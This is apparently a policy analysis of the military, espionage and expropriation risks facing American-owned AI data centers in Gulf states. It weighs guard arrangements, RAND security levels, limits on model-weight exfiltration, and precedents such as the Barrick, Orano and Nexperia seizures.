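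The IRGC also called the attack a response to US strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). This looks like a claim of reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop its own violations. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that a state may direct reprisals only at the state responsible for the original violation, and only after giving a warning and trying other means. Its example is that Iran can't answer American violations by attacking targets in Kuwait. The same reasoning probably protects the data center in Bahrain, although Iran could reply that the data center's owner is American.

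Another problem with Iran's case is that AWS's Bahrain region had been completely offline since April. The July strike therefore offered no clear military advantage, unless Iran had good evidence that a military planned to use the site after repairs.

Lawyers disagree about how firmly to judge the March strikes. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) gives more weight to the possibility that the sites were lawful military targets but does not conclude that the strikes were lawful. Just Security's analysis of the Amazon attacks says that a definite judgment is impossible without knowing what the sites were used for. That caution seems right for March, but the public case for the July strike is weaker.

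These analyses don't discuss guards, but their effect on a site's status is fairly clear under the Article 52(2) test. Ordinary police usually count as civilians, and protecting a building from thieves contributes nothing to military action. A few soldiers at the gate would not make the server hall a military objective either, but soldiers are lawful targets wherever they are, so an enemy could lawfully aim at them. Damage to the hall would then count as incidental, and the attacker would have to weigh it against the expected military gain. An owner should therefore prefer police to soldiers for routine duty. If the UAE National Guard is to supply the guards, the owner should ask whether it belongs to the armed forces.

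The risk grows if soldiers use the building for their own operations. Under the majority view, military use of any part of a structure makes the whole structure a military objective. A barracks or command post inside a data center could therefore expose all of it to lawful attack.

The interceptors planned for the Abu Dhabi project raise the same problem. Air defense systems are military objectives by nature, even when they protect civilians. The law assesses each structure separately, so a launcher some distance away does not change the data center's civilian status. A launcher on the roof might change it, and would in any case put a lawful target within a few meters of the servers. The owner should ask for launchers and radars to be placed as far from the halls as their range allows. The owner's employees should not operate them, since a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses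 protection from attack while doing so.

Military workloads are a more serious legal risk than guards. In a shared cloud, a military customer's data may sit in the same building as a bank's, separated only by software. If the military use meets the Article 52(2) test, the whole building becomes a military objective. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker then need not count damage to the civilian servers inside when judging whether the harm is excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count it. The US position therefore gives an American cloud company's civilian customers less protection than the Red Cross position does.

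Physically separating military from civilian work is the best remedy. The owner can refuse military work at the site or confine it to a separate building. The reported Emirati idea of putting military data inside mountains would help the other sites if it moved military work out of them. Hickey and colleagues also recommend that companies tell host governments and possible attackers that a site is civilian and explain how an attack would harm the public. They concede that many companies can't yet fully separate the two kinds of work.

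These steps would deprive an attacker of a legal justification but may not prevent an attack. Rezaei said that strikes on American targets would cause an economic crisis worse than the Great Depression, though economic harm alone is not a military advantage under Article 52(2). An owner in the Gulf should keep military work out of the building and still plan for an Iranian attack.

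## How guarding can become espionage

Even if an owner keeps military work out of the building, the guards may still report what they see to the host's intelligence service. There appears to be no public case of a uniformed guard spying on an AI data center, so an owner has to judge the risk from what guards ordinarily see and handle, and from cases in which governments recruited other insiders.

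### What a spy might want from the site

Model weights are probably the most valuable target, but a guard would find them hard to steal. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, points out that nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation. A thief would have to send the weights out over a network or carry out a copy on a storage device.

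A second target is the integrity of the hardware, meaning that the machines contain only the parts and software the owner expects. Someone who tampers with a server or a cooling controller doesn't have to carry anything away, and the altered part may leak information or cause a failure months later. Shah and Feldman (2026) point out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that staff swap servers constantly, that short-term local contractors often do the work, and that tampering is much easier overseas, where oversight is weaker.

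Even a small amount of customer data can be worth stealing. A host government may want the records of a single dissident, which might take up only a few kilobytes.

Knowledge of staff and routines is the easiest to collect, because a spy can get much of it without entering the building. It includes shift times, the gaps between cameras and the names of the engineers with the most access. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cites a Heathrow Airport employee who dropped an unencrypted memory stick in a London street in 2017. The stick held patrol details, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen. At a data center, such knowledge mainly helps a spy decide whom to bribe or threaten.

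Guards could also pick up technical know-how, though this is probably a smaller concern at most overseas sites. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that the methods behind AI models can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Most researchers who know these methods work elsewhere, but they do visit, and a guard may overhear them.

### What each guard post gives access to

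An owner can assess a guard post by listing everything a guard there could see, touch or let through on an ordinary shift without breaking a rule. The owner should then assume that the host's intelligence service can use all of that access. The table rates six common posts this way. The ratings are judgments about a site with ordinary commercial controls, and an owner should redo them for the actual building.

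| Post | Model weights | Hardware | Customer data | Staff and routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate duty | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Patrol of the grounds | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Visitor and delivery checks | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Camera and badge control | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Escorting in the inner perimeter | High | High | High | Medium |
| Emergency entry | High | High | High | Low |

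A guard on gate duty learns the staff's faces, shifts and license plates, and when the chip supplier's engineers visit. A private guard might do little with this information, but a police force can match it with border records and street camera footage to work out where an engineer lives. The owner can keep names and job titles off the gate computer by having it show only a photograph and whether the person may enter. The guard will still recognize people, so staff should know how to report an unusually friendly approach. A second door under the owner's control keeps anyone the guard wrongly admits away from the servers.

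Patrols learn the layout of the fence, the cameras and the power yard, and they pass close to outdoor cooling equipment and cable routes. Locked cabinets with alarms, watched by the owner's cameras, limit what a patrol can touch. Electronic equipment also gives off faint signals that a nearby receiver can sometimes pick up. Many experts think capturing a full set of weights this way is infeasible, according to RAND, but an attacker might get an encryption key. Patrol routes should therefore stay some distance from the walls of the server halls.

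A guard who checks visitors and deliveries learns which companies service the site and, from the shipping papers, what equipment is arriving. The greater danger is that the guard may be left alone with the hardware. An owner can let guards inspect the truck and driver but require one of its own employees to be present when anyone opens a sealed crate. That employee should check the seals and compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's list. These checks are necessary even with honest guards, because customs officers and freight companies handled the crate first. Outgoing shipments need similar care, since a discarded storage drive may still hold model weights or customer records unless the owner destroys it on site.

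Camera and badge control is the guard post an owner should be most reluctant to hand over. The operator of these systems can follow everyone in the building and may be able to read a screen through a camera. An operator with full rights could also issue a valid badge or delete the record of a visit. RAND describes how activists broke into the systems of Verkada, a camera company, and got live feeds and archives from hundreds of thousands of cameras. A host-state force running the control room would have similar access at one site without having to break in. The owner can instead give the police a live picture of the outer fence and keep control of everything else. Two people should have to approve each new badge, and the system should immediately copy its logs to another country.

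A guard who escorts visitors goes wherever they go, which may include the server room. If police provide the escorts, the safety rule that nobody walks around alone gives officers a reason to be inside every day. The owner's employees should escort visitors instead, taking over from the guard at the inner door. Where the law requires an officer inside, the employees should escort the officer too.

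An emergency gives outsiders the widest access with the least supervision, because firefighters and police come in while the staff are leaving. The owner can't safely lock rescuers out, but it can agree on routes in advance, send a trained employee with each team when that is safe, and record the entry on cameras that have backup power. Afterwards its staff should count the drives, inspect the machines and change any keys that someone could have copied. Inspecting a hall with thousands of servers could take days, so it helps to keep stored copies of the weights in a small separate room that rescuers seldom need to enter. These precautions would not stop a government that decided to force its way in. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

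The ratings apply to a guard who stays in one post. An officer who works at the gate one month and in the camera room the next can combine what each post reveals, and the commander may receive reports from every post. Frequent rotation off the site keeps officers from becoming too familiar with the staff, but it also lets more people see the site. A small, stable team with narrow duties is therefore probably better for any post near the inner perimeter.

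### RAND's security levels

How strict these controls need to be depends on the attacker. RAND drew up five security levels for protecting model weights after interviewing 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. For each level, RAND describes the attackers that a system can probably stop and suggests measures for stopping them. The draft SL5 standard is named after the highest level.

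| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of physical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The usual protection at a cloud company's data center |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guards; restrictions on visitors and a log of their visits |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times; regular sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices |
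| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | More guards and sensors; a detailed log of all access; no personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Still more guarding; supervision of everyone; rigorous device inspections |

SL4 and SL5 both assume a capable state adversary and differ mainly in how much effort the state makes. SL4 covers operations that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful they prioritize. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. This is awkward abroad, because an American company would be asking US agencies to help secure a building against the host government.

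SL3 is meant to protect against insiders such as disgruntled employees. A guard who secretly works for the host's intelligence service is also an insider, but he has a state's money and technical experts behind him. An owner who takes the host seriously as a threat should therefore aim for at least SL4.

Even SL4 may be too optimistic at such a site. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal weights secretly from outside. RAND warns that security will be significantly harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for operations on their own soil. The levels also require more guarding as the threat grows, but don't specify whom the guards should answer to. Adding twenty police officers would therefore bring an owner closer to the SL4 guarding requirement on paper while giving the host state more people inside the perimeter.

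Experts agree much less about the upper security levels than about the lower ones. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. An owner should treat SL4 as a planning target, since nobody has shown that it would work.

A landlord's certificate under an ordinary security standard is even weaker evidence that the building could resist a state. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another US think tank, compared the most widely used standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models. It found that the standards were not designed for such sites, although many of their controls are still useful.

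### How long it takes to copy a model

One of the SL4 measures is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. A hypothetical example shows why this can help. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits, and a thief has found a way to send them out over the network:

- At 1 gigabit per second, the copy takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.
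- At 1 megabit per second, it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

The first copy could be finished before a night shift ends, while the second would give the owner half a year to notice, and the company may have released a better model by then.

The extra time is useful only if someone is watching for theft. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, in which case 185 days would be too short. Normal traffic can also hide a theft, and FAI warns that common monitoring techniques may not be feasible at the speeds of an AI training cluster. Even isolated networks are hard to seal. One expert told RAND that networks for classified information made unintended outside connections about 300 times a year.

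Experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits are practical. They are difficult partly because an inference site exists to send data out. If each user receives about 100 bytes of text a second, a 1-megabit connection can serve 1,250 people at once. A large site serves many more, so it needs a faster connection, which a thief might also use. A storage server that only occasionally loads new models can work under a much tighter limit, so the owner should limit that server first.

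A limit on outgoing data does little to prevent the theft of customer data. At 1 megabit per second, a 10-kilobyte file about one person takes less than a tenth of a second to send. The owner therefore has to control who can open the records.

The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage device out the door. A pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes. Training sites are especially exposed because they save checkpoints of the unfinished model so that training can resume after a failure. FAI notes that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. Encryption makes a stolen drive much less useful as long as the thief can't get the keys.

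At many sites, the guard at the gate is the last person who could catch someone leaving with a stolen drive, and that guard may be the thief's accomplice. The owner should therefore have its own employees search people as they leave the server rooms, and keep a drive count that someone in another country can check. The gate guard can repeat the search, but the owner shouldn't depend on it.

### The Saudi recruitment of Twitter employees

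Court records show that Gulf governments have paid people with privileged access or skills to obtain private data. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), Ahmad Abouammo gave a high-level Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents while working in Twitter's San Francisco office. The official sent him $300,000.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*, Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa, which brought him into contact with officials there. In December 2014 he met the Saudi official in London and received a luxury watch, which he later valued at $42,000 when he tried to sell it. He then repeatedly looked at private information about several accounts, including that of an influential critic of the royal family. Part of the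 money reached him through a bank account in Lebanon in his father's name.

Prosecutors also charged a second Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, with acting as a Saudi agent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. A co-defendant whom prosecutors described as even more culpable than Abouammo fled to Saudi Arabia and never stood trial.

A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as a foreign agent and of several other crimes, though it acquitted him on five fraud charges. In June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed a lower court's ruling on one charge, faking an invoice to mislead the FBI. The justices held that prosecutors should have tried him for it in Seattle, where he made the invoice, rather than in San Francisco. They did not dispute that he had sold the information.

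The case is good evidence that a Saudi official was willing to bribe an American company's employee, even one outside Saudi Arabia, for data about critics of the government. But Abouammo was an office worker with an account on Twitter's systems. The case doesn't show that Saudi Arabia uses uniformed guards to spy on companies, or that it has tried to steal model weights.

### The Americans who hacked for the UAE

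In the UAE case, the US Department of Justice's *Information*, the charging document from September 2021, accused Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, former members of the US military and intelligence agencies, of building hacking systems for UAE government agencies. One system, called Karma, could get into certain smartphones without the owner clicking on anything. When the phones' maker fixed the flaw Karma relied on, the men obtained a new way in and built a second version.

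*Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) describes how the men came to this work. CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor with a US export license, had originally hired former American intelligence staff to help the UAE set up its cyber agency. In late 2015 an Emirati company, DarkMatter, took over the project and offered several of them much higher salaries. Some refused and left. According to press reports cited in the paper, the hackers first targeted the Islamic State but later also targeted journalists and human rights activists.

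In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, the three defendants admitted their conduct under oath. They agreed to pay a combined $1.685 million and never to work for the UAE's security services again. In return, prosecutors would drop the charges after three years if the men complied. Van Grack and Folio, two former Justice Department lawyers, call the deal extraordinarily lenient. They think prosecutors would have had trouble proving that the men knew their work was illegal, partly because so many of their colleagues had done similar things.

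This case shows that UAE agencies had advanced remote hacking tools by 2016 and paid foreigners to run them. Hiring Americans does not guarantee loyalty either, since these hackers learned their skills in US service. But the case is even weaker evidence about guards than the Twitter case, because the hackers worked remotely and the charges mention no guards or data centers. If anything, the charges suggest that the UAE could try to get what it wanted without sending anyone into a building.

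### Reasons a host might leave its guards out of it

The court cases are consistent with the reasonable objection that a host government would be foolish to spy through the guards it has publicly assigned to a site. If a theft were proven, the host could lose American chips and investment, and other foreign companies would start to doubt their own guards. The host can also buy much of what it wants. G42, for example, has negotiated access to Microsoft's AI services.

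This is a strong reason for a government to avoid an obvious theft, but a weaker reason to avoid quiet copying, because the fear of discovery deters only when discovery is likely. The owner can give a host more reason to expect discovery by keeping logs outside the country, counting drives and carrying out unannounced inspections.

Remote hacking may also be easier. RAND notes that attackers usually consider physical intrusion riskier, since they are more likely to get caught and courts often punish it more heavily. But a host state faces much less of that risk at home, where its own police would investigate the break-in. It could also combine the two methods, for instance by having a guard let in a technician to help the hackers.

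A site in the United States would also have an insider problem. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the Washington think tank American Security Project, finds no federal requirement for background checks on everyone with access to an AI data center. It cites industry surveys in which breaches by insiders were five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders. The important difference is that US authorities can pursue a suspected insider who is in the United States. The FBI could interview Abouammo at his home in Seattle, but it could not arrest the co-defendant who had reached Saudi Arabia. An owner who suspects a police officer in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would have to complain to that officer's superiors.

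Local technicians who replace servers have better access than guards, since they handle the hardware every day and have a good excuse for carrying drives. Strict rules for guards would achieve little if the landlord's technicians could walk through the same rooms unsupervised.

A host that wanted the weights would probably try hacking first, or recruit a technician. Its guards would be more useful in support, by identifying a technician with money troubles or opening a door at the right moment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered recruitment and similar human methods highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. An owner with a limited budget should therefore protect information about its staff and put its own people at the inner doors before it develops elaborate rules for the gate.

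### Whether secrets could reach China

American officials have worried for years that Gulf states might pass advanced technology to China. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) notes that China is the UAE's largest non-oil trading partner, that the two countries' air forces have trained together in Xinjiang, and that Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser, has built close connections in Beijing. The paper says Saudi Arabia may be an even less reliable partner. China is Saudi Arabia's biggest trading partner and the largest buyer of its oil.

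They also find it revealing that China did not protest when G42 cut its ties with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei in 2023, since Beijing usually objects to such decisions. They presumably suspect that China expected to keep some other form of access. That is possible, but China's silence is weak evidence for it, because China may simply have decided that a quarrel with the UAE would do it more harm than good.

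There is also good evidence against the risk of leaks to China. G42 sold its stakes in some Chinese companies and removed Huawei equipment as part of its deal with Microsoft. In May 2025, when Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote, China could not make enough advanced AI chips for its own market, let alone replace American supplies to the Gulf. A host that gave American secrets to Beijing would have risked losing chips it could not get elsewhere. It would also have little reason to share a stolen model that it could keep for itself. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept that limited chip sales, especially to sites that US companies run, carry less risk. They cite no case in which either Gulf state passed American model weights to China.

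A deliberate transfer by the government is therefore possible but seems unlikely while the Gulf depends on American chips. An unapproved leak is easier to imagine. China's intelligence services could bribe a guard or technician directly, and even a host that was trying to protect the site might not find out.

Chinese companies may even be in the same building. Shah and Feldman report that more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers use colocation, in which several companies rent space in one facility. An American company's servers can stand a few inches from a Chinese tenant's, and landlords rarely reveal who the other tenants are. The guards must then admit the Chinese tenant's staff too. Shah and Feldman are mainly concerned with Southeast Asia, where companies from both countries compete for scarce space. The large Gulf campuses may be less exposed if they admit only approved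 American tenants.

A January 2025 US rule would have required companies to keep model weights on servers separate from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman consider it effectively dead, so the owner has to get similar protection from the landlord. Before signing a lease, the owner should ask for the names of all other tenants and their maintenance contractors, and for the right to leave if a new tenant creates an unacceptable risk.

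## How a host can pressure the owner or take the site

A host government may want things it can't get by spying, such as more tax from the owner, a larger share of the computing capacity or a change of policy in Washington. It can press for these by making the site hard to run, and in the extreme case it can take the site. There is no public record of a government seizing a foreign-owned AI data center. The closest precedents involve an air base, two mines, several hundred airliners and a chipmaker.

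### The steps from delay to seizure

Governments usually start with milder measures than sending in troops, ones they can reverse quickly or describe as routine. The table lists seven steps in rough order of severity, with a judgment on how much the host's control of the guards matters at each. A government can skip steps or take several at once.

| Step | What it could look like at a data center | Does control of the guards matter? |
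|---|---|---|
| Slower permits | Visas, customs clearance for spare parts or a new power connection take months | No. Ministries and utilities can do this from their offices |
| Refused entry | The gate turns back technicians, fuel trucks or deliveries | A great deal, although immigration officers can also stop foreign staff at the airport |
| Withdrawn protection | Police leave their posts or stop answering alarms | A great deal. The host can only withdraw protection it was providing |
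| Detained staff | Police arrest a local manager on tax or security charges | Little. Police can make the arrest at the manager's home |
| Blocked removal of equipment | The owner can't ship servers or drives out of the country | Somewhat. Customs can stop them at the port, but a guard at the loading dock stops them sooner |
| Occupation | Soldiers or a court-appointed manager take over the site | Somewhat. Guards already there make it faster and quieter |
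| Transfer of title | A law or court order makes the state the owner | No |

Replacing police with private guards would therefore make it harder for the host to refuse entry or withdraw protection, and would slow an occupation. The other steps would remain almost as easy as before. The host could still refuse entry by having police set up a checkpoint on the public road outside.

A host that controls the guards can also deny more easily that it is applying pressure. When a ministry refuses a visa, the owner usually has a letter to show its embassy, but when guards refuse entry at the gate, there may be no record. The owner should log each gate refusal with the time, the officer's name and the reason given. One refusal means little, but five in the month before a contract negotiation would be worth raising with the host's foreign ministry.

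### Incirlik Air Base in Turkey

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military attempted a coup. At about 7:30 the next morning, Turkish authorities cut commercial power to Incirlik, an air base that Turkey owns and the United States was using to bomb the Islamic State. The base also housed American nuclear weapons. By 10:30 Turkey had closed the surrounding airspace, and US combat flights did not resume until the afternoon of 17 July, according to Stars and Stripes (2016).

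Turkey may not have meant the airspace closure and power cut as pressure. A spokesman for the Turkish presidency, quoted by Fortune (2016), called the closure a temporary safety measure to keep the base from being used in further attacks. Turkish authorities also arrested the base's Turkish commander for alleged complicity in the coup. But on the same Saturday, President Erdogan asked the United States to extradite Fethullah Gulen, the cleric he blamed for the coup, and his prime minister said that any country supporting Gulen would be an enemy. Some analysts feared that Turkey had closed the airspace to pressure the United States. The safety explanation fits the airspace closure well but the power cut less well, because the power stayed off until 22 July, five days after flights had resumed.

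The Americans had their own armed guards at Incirlik throughout. *Day or night, 39th SFS shield Incirlik* (Nieves Camacho, 2016) describes US security forces manning every section of the base around the clock. These guards could do nothing about the power supply or the airspace. Incirlik is the clearest example of a host disrupting a well-guarded foreign operation without controlling its guards.

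The United States responded by offering to help investigate the coup, while Secretary of State John Kerry warned Turkey that hints of American involvement would damage relations. It also had alternatives, since coalition aircraft were flying from several other places in the region. The base ran on backup generators, and U.S. European Command's *Power restored at Incirlik Air Base* reported a steady flow of food, water and fuel.

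A large data center would struggle to run for a week without grid power. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site at full load would need about 600,000 liters a day, or about 20 tanker trucks. Operators often store only enough fuel for a day or two. After that, the site depends on whoever controls the gate to let fuel trucks in. A host that controls both the grid and the guards can therefore shut down a data center within days without entering it.

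### Barrick's gold mine in Mali

Loulo-Gounkoto is Mali's largest gold mining complex. The Canadian company Barrick owns 80 percent of it and the Malian state owns the rest. In 2023 the two sides began negotiating over a new mining code that raised taxes and gave the state a larger share of gold mines. Mali's military government then increased the pressure over about a year:

- In November 2024 it blocked the mine's gold exports, according to Kitco's *Barrick Mining's gold complex placed under state control in Mali* (2025), and detained four Malian employees of Barrick.
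- In December it issued an arrest warrant for Barrick's chief executive, Mark Bristow. Barrick filed for international arbitration the same month.
- On 11 January 2025 it flew about three tons of gold, worth $245 million, out of the mine by helicopter, according to Reuters' *Barrick to suspend operations in Mali after gold seized* (2025). Three days later Barrick suspended operations.
- On 16 June a court in Bamako, the capital, handed the mine to an outside administrator.
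- In July a military helicopter took another ton of gold, worth about $107 million.

The July flight is the most instructive for anyone choosing guards. Mining Weekly's *Mali military helicopter airlifts gold from Barrick-owned Loulo-Gounkoto*, a Reuters account that relies on unnamed sources, reports that the mine's own security team escorted the helicopter's passengers to the plant where the gold was stored. The guards were presumably following the orders of the court-appointed administrator, who was running the site by then, so they need not have been disloyal. Private guards work for whoever lawfully runs the site, and a local court can put someone else in charge.

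Barrick told investors that it kept its 80 percent share of the mine but had lost operational control, so it had to stop consolidating the mine in its accounts. It had few ways to put pressure on Mali in return. The suspension cost the government revenue, but it also cost Barrick money when Reuters estimated that a reopened mine could earn at least $1 billion in a year. Barrick's mining license was due to expire in February 2026, which gave Mali a deadline to use against it.

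The detention of four employees probably put even more pressure on Barrick. When asked in November 2025 whether Barrick might sell its Malian mines, interim chief executive Mark Hill said that getting the four out of jail came before anything else in Mali (Mining Weekly, 2025). All four were Malian citizens, so evacuating foreign staff would not have protected them.

The two sides settled on 24 November 2025. Barrick paid $437 million and withdrew its arbitration claims, according to Mining Technology, and Mali dropped its charges. The employees went free within days, and Barrick regained control of the mine on 16 December. It also got the gold back. The payment was $67 million more than the $370 million Barrick had offered earlier, although the two sums may not cover the same claims. Production has since recovered, and Barrick's share reached 152,000 ounces in the first half of 2026, according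 to Ecofin Agency's *Barrick's Mali Gold Complex Rebounds After Shutdown*.

Mali held the gold, the mine and four people until Barrick paid, but never transferred title to the mine. Afterwards, it still had an experienced foreign company running the mine and paying taxes. A host that wants money or a better contract would have good reason to do the same.

### Orano's uranium mine in Niger

Niger nationalized SOMAÏR, a company that had mined uranium at Arlit, in the north of the country, since 1971. Orano, a nuclear fuel company owned by the French state, held 63.4 percent of SOMAÏR, and Niger's state mining company held the rest. Relations had collapsed after a military coup in July 2023.

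Niger's government first obstructed the sale of uranium from SOMAÏR's mine, which left the company short of money. SOMAÏR then stopped carrying out its board's decisions, although Orano owned most of its shares. In December 2024 Orano announced that the Nigerien authorities had taken operational control. Its statement describes interference in how the company was run and mentions no assault on the mine. A foreign owner can evidently lose a site through the local managers, without anyone taking it by force.

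In May 2025 Niger detained Orano's representative in the country, Ibrahim Courmo. On 19 June the government nationalized SOMAÏR and promised to compensate its former shareholders, minus what they owed. According to APA News (2025), the government complained that Orano had taken 86.3 percent of the uranium sold since 1971, much more than its stake. It also accused Orano of withdrawing its French staff without notice and disconnecting the mine's IT system in December 2024.

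An owner that plans to disable its machines remotely in a crisis should expect an accusation like Niger's IT complaint. Orano had lost control that same month, so it may have disconnected the system to protect itself, but Niger presented the disconnection as sabotage by a disloyal company and used it to justify the nationalization. An owner should put its right to disconnect in writing well before it needs to use it.

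Orano went to arbitration, and on 23 September 2025 a tribunal ordered Niger not to sell the uranium and asked it to release Courmo, according to Orano's *The ICSID Arbitral Tribunal Opposes the Sale by the State of Niger*. A shipment left the mine anyway in November. Niger then stored uranium at an air force base near the capital's airport, according to The Deep Dive's *Niger Signals Orano Thaw With Somair Uranium Handback*, and an attack in the area in early 2026 raised fears for the uranium's safety.

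The tribunal's order may still have had some effect. Orano had threatened legal action, including criminal complaints, against any third party that helped take the uranium. By the end of May 2026, Niger had exported no uranium since the nationalization, and more than 1,800 tonnes, worth about $380 million, remained in the country, according to *Uranium du Niger* (Hessoun, 2026). Niger nonetheless gave Orano's former mining permit to a new state company in August, according to *Niger awards Arlit uranium mining permit to state-owned company* (World Nuclear News, 2026). In September, Niger's prime minister said that the country would sell its uranium itself.

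An owner of AI compute would find it harder to make seized chips worthless in this way. Uranium earns nothing until a foreign buyer accepts the legal risk, but a government can use the chips itself, for its ministries, its army or a state-backed AI company. Legal threats would mainly discourage foreign customers from renting the machines.

### Leased aircraft in Russia

Russia was able to keep several hundred foreign-owned airliners because its airlines already had them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, EU sanctions required leasing companies to end their Russian contracts by 28 March. More than 400 leased aircraft, worth about $10 billion, were in the country or flying for its airlines. On 10 March the Russian government banned the export of aircraft. Four days later President Putin signed a law that let airlines register foreign-owned planes in Russia and keep flying them.

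The owners recovered some planes that were abroad and sought insurance money for most of the others. AerCap, the largest lessor, received $645 million in a 2023 settlement over 17 aircraft and some spare engines that Aeroflot was using. Several lessors also sued their own insurers in London. In June 2025 the High Court ruled that the lessors had lost the planes on 10 March 2022, the day of the export ban, because of an act of the Russian government. The insurers who covered war and political risks therefore had to pay, and AerCap was awarded about $1 billion.

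The ruling came more than three years after the loss. The insurers had disputed both the cause and the date, partly because "all risks" and war-risk policies had different limits and exclusions. An owner of AI compute could face the same dispute if a host slowly tightened its control, since it might be hard to say when the owner lost the chips. The log of refusals at the gate would then be useful evidence.

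The aircraft case closely resembles that of a data center where an American company owns the chips but a local company owns the building and employs most of the technicians. The host doesn't have to send anyone to occupy such a site. It can forbid anyone to remove the equipment and tell the local company to keep running it. Guards would matter only if the American company tried to remove the chips.

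### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

Civilian governments in countries at peace also seize control of foreign-owned companies. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that are widely used in cars. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law, the Goods Availability Act, to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The minister feared that the company's Chinese leadership would move technology and production out of Europe. A week later, at the request of Nexperia's Dutch managers, an Amsterdam court suspended its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under the control of an independent custodian.

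Wingtech lost control of its company within about a week through a Dutch ministerial order and a court ruling, though it remained the legal owner. The Netherlands used no police or soldiers, so Wingtech could not have prevented this by hiring every guard at the headquarters.

China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Most of Nexperia's chips went through a factory in China for final assembly, so carmakers in several countries soon faced shortages. Nexperia's Dutch management then stopped sending silicon wafers to that factory. On 19 November the minister suspended the order after talks with Beijing, although the court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended.

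China could retaliate effectively because an essential stage of production was on its territory. The hope that American control of chip supplies will protect American data centers rests on the same reasoning. But although China's retaliation persuaded the minister to suspend the order, it did not give Wingtech its company back.

### What a host would gain from seized compute

A government that took an AI data center would have working machines from the first day. The host controls the electricity supply, and a Gulf host, unlike a Sahel government taking over a mine, already has local firms that know how to run the site. It is less clear how long the machines would remain useful without their makers' support.

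A host that seized AI chips and could get no replacements would gradually lose computing capacity to hardware faults. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, the loss would be about 9 percent a year, and a host that started with 100,000 chips would have about 75,000 after three years (100,000 × 0.91³). The real decline could be slower, because technicians can repair some faults and take parts from dead servers, or faster, because a failed switch or cooling pump can idle many healthy chips.

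Russia's airlines lost official support for their Western planes in 2022, but kept most of them flying by stripping some for parts and importing other parts through third countries. A determined host might do at least as well at running a seized data center without the manufacturers' support, because data center equipment is easier to smuggle than jet engines and a server failure doesn't endanger lives.

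Software and staff are probably the tighter limits on what a host could do with a seized site. The machines would keep the software they already have, but they would not get security fixes or support for new kinds of models. Few engineers have kept tens of thousands of chips working together on one training run, and the American ones would leave or stop helping remotely. The host would probably use the site more for running finished models than for training new ones, because running them is easier. A rich host could also recruit engineers abroad, as the UAE did with hackers.

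Seized chips would fall behind the frontier, but the host could train increasingly capable models on them as algorithms improved. Egan reports that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs an entire cluster today would need an eighth of it in two years. The most advanced developers would have moved on to much larger clusters by then, but a host that wanted a capable surveillance system or a good military planning tool might not care whether its models were the most advanced.

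A host would most likely run the site where it stands, so occupation is a more realistic danger than a raid. Moving the equipment would be slow, and servers are worth far less by weight than gold. The ton of gold that left Loulo-Gounkoto by helicopter was worth $107 million. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and costs roughly $300,000, so a ton of them is worth only $2 million to $3 million. The chips also need the power and cooling that the building provides.

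Model weights need separate planning because a copy stays useful to the host even if it later returns the building. But openly seizing the site is a poor way to get the weights, because it warns the owner. If the stored weights are encrypted and the keys are in another country, the owner can withhold the keys, leaving the host with the chips but no usable model. A host that mainly wanted the weights would do better to copy them secretly, and might seize the site only afterward.

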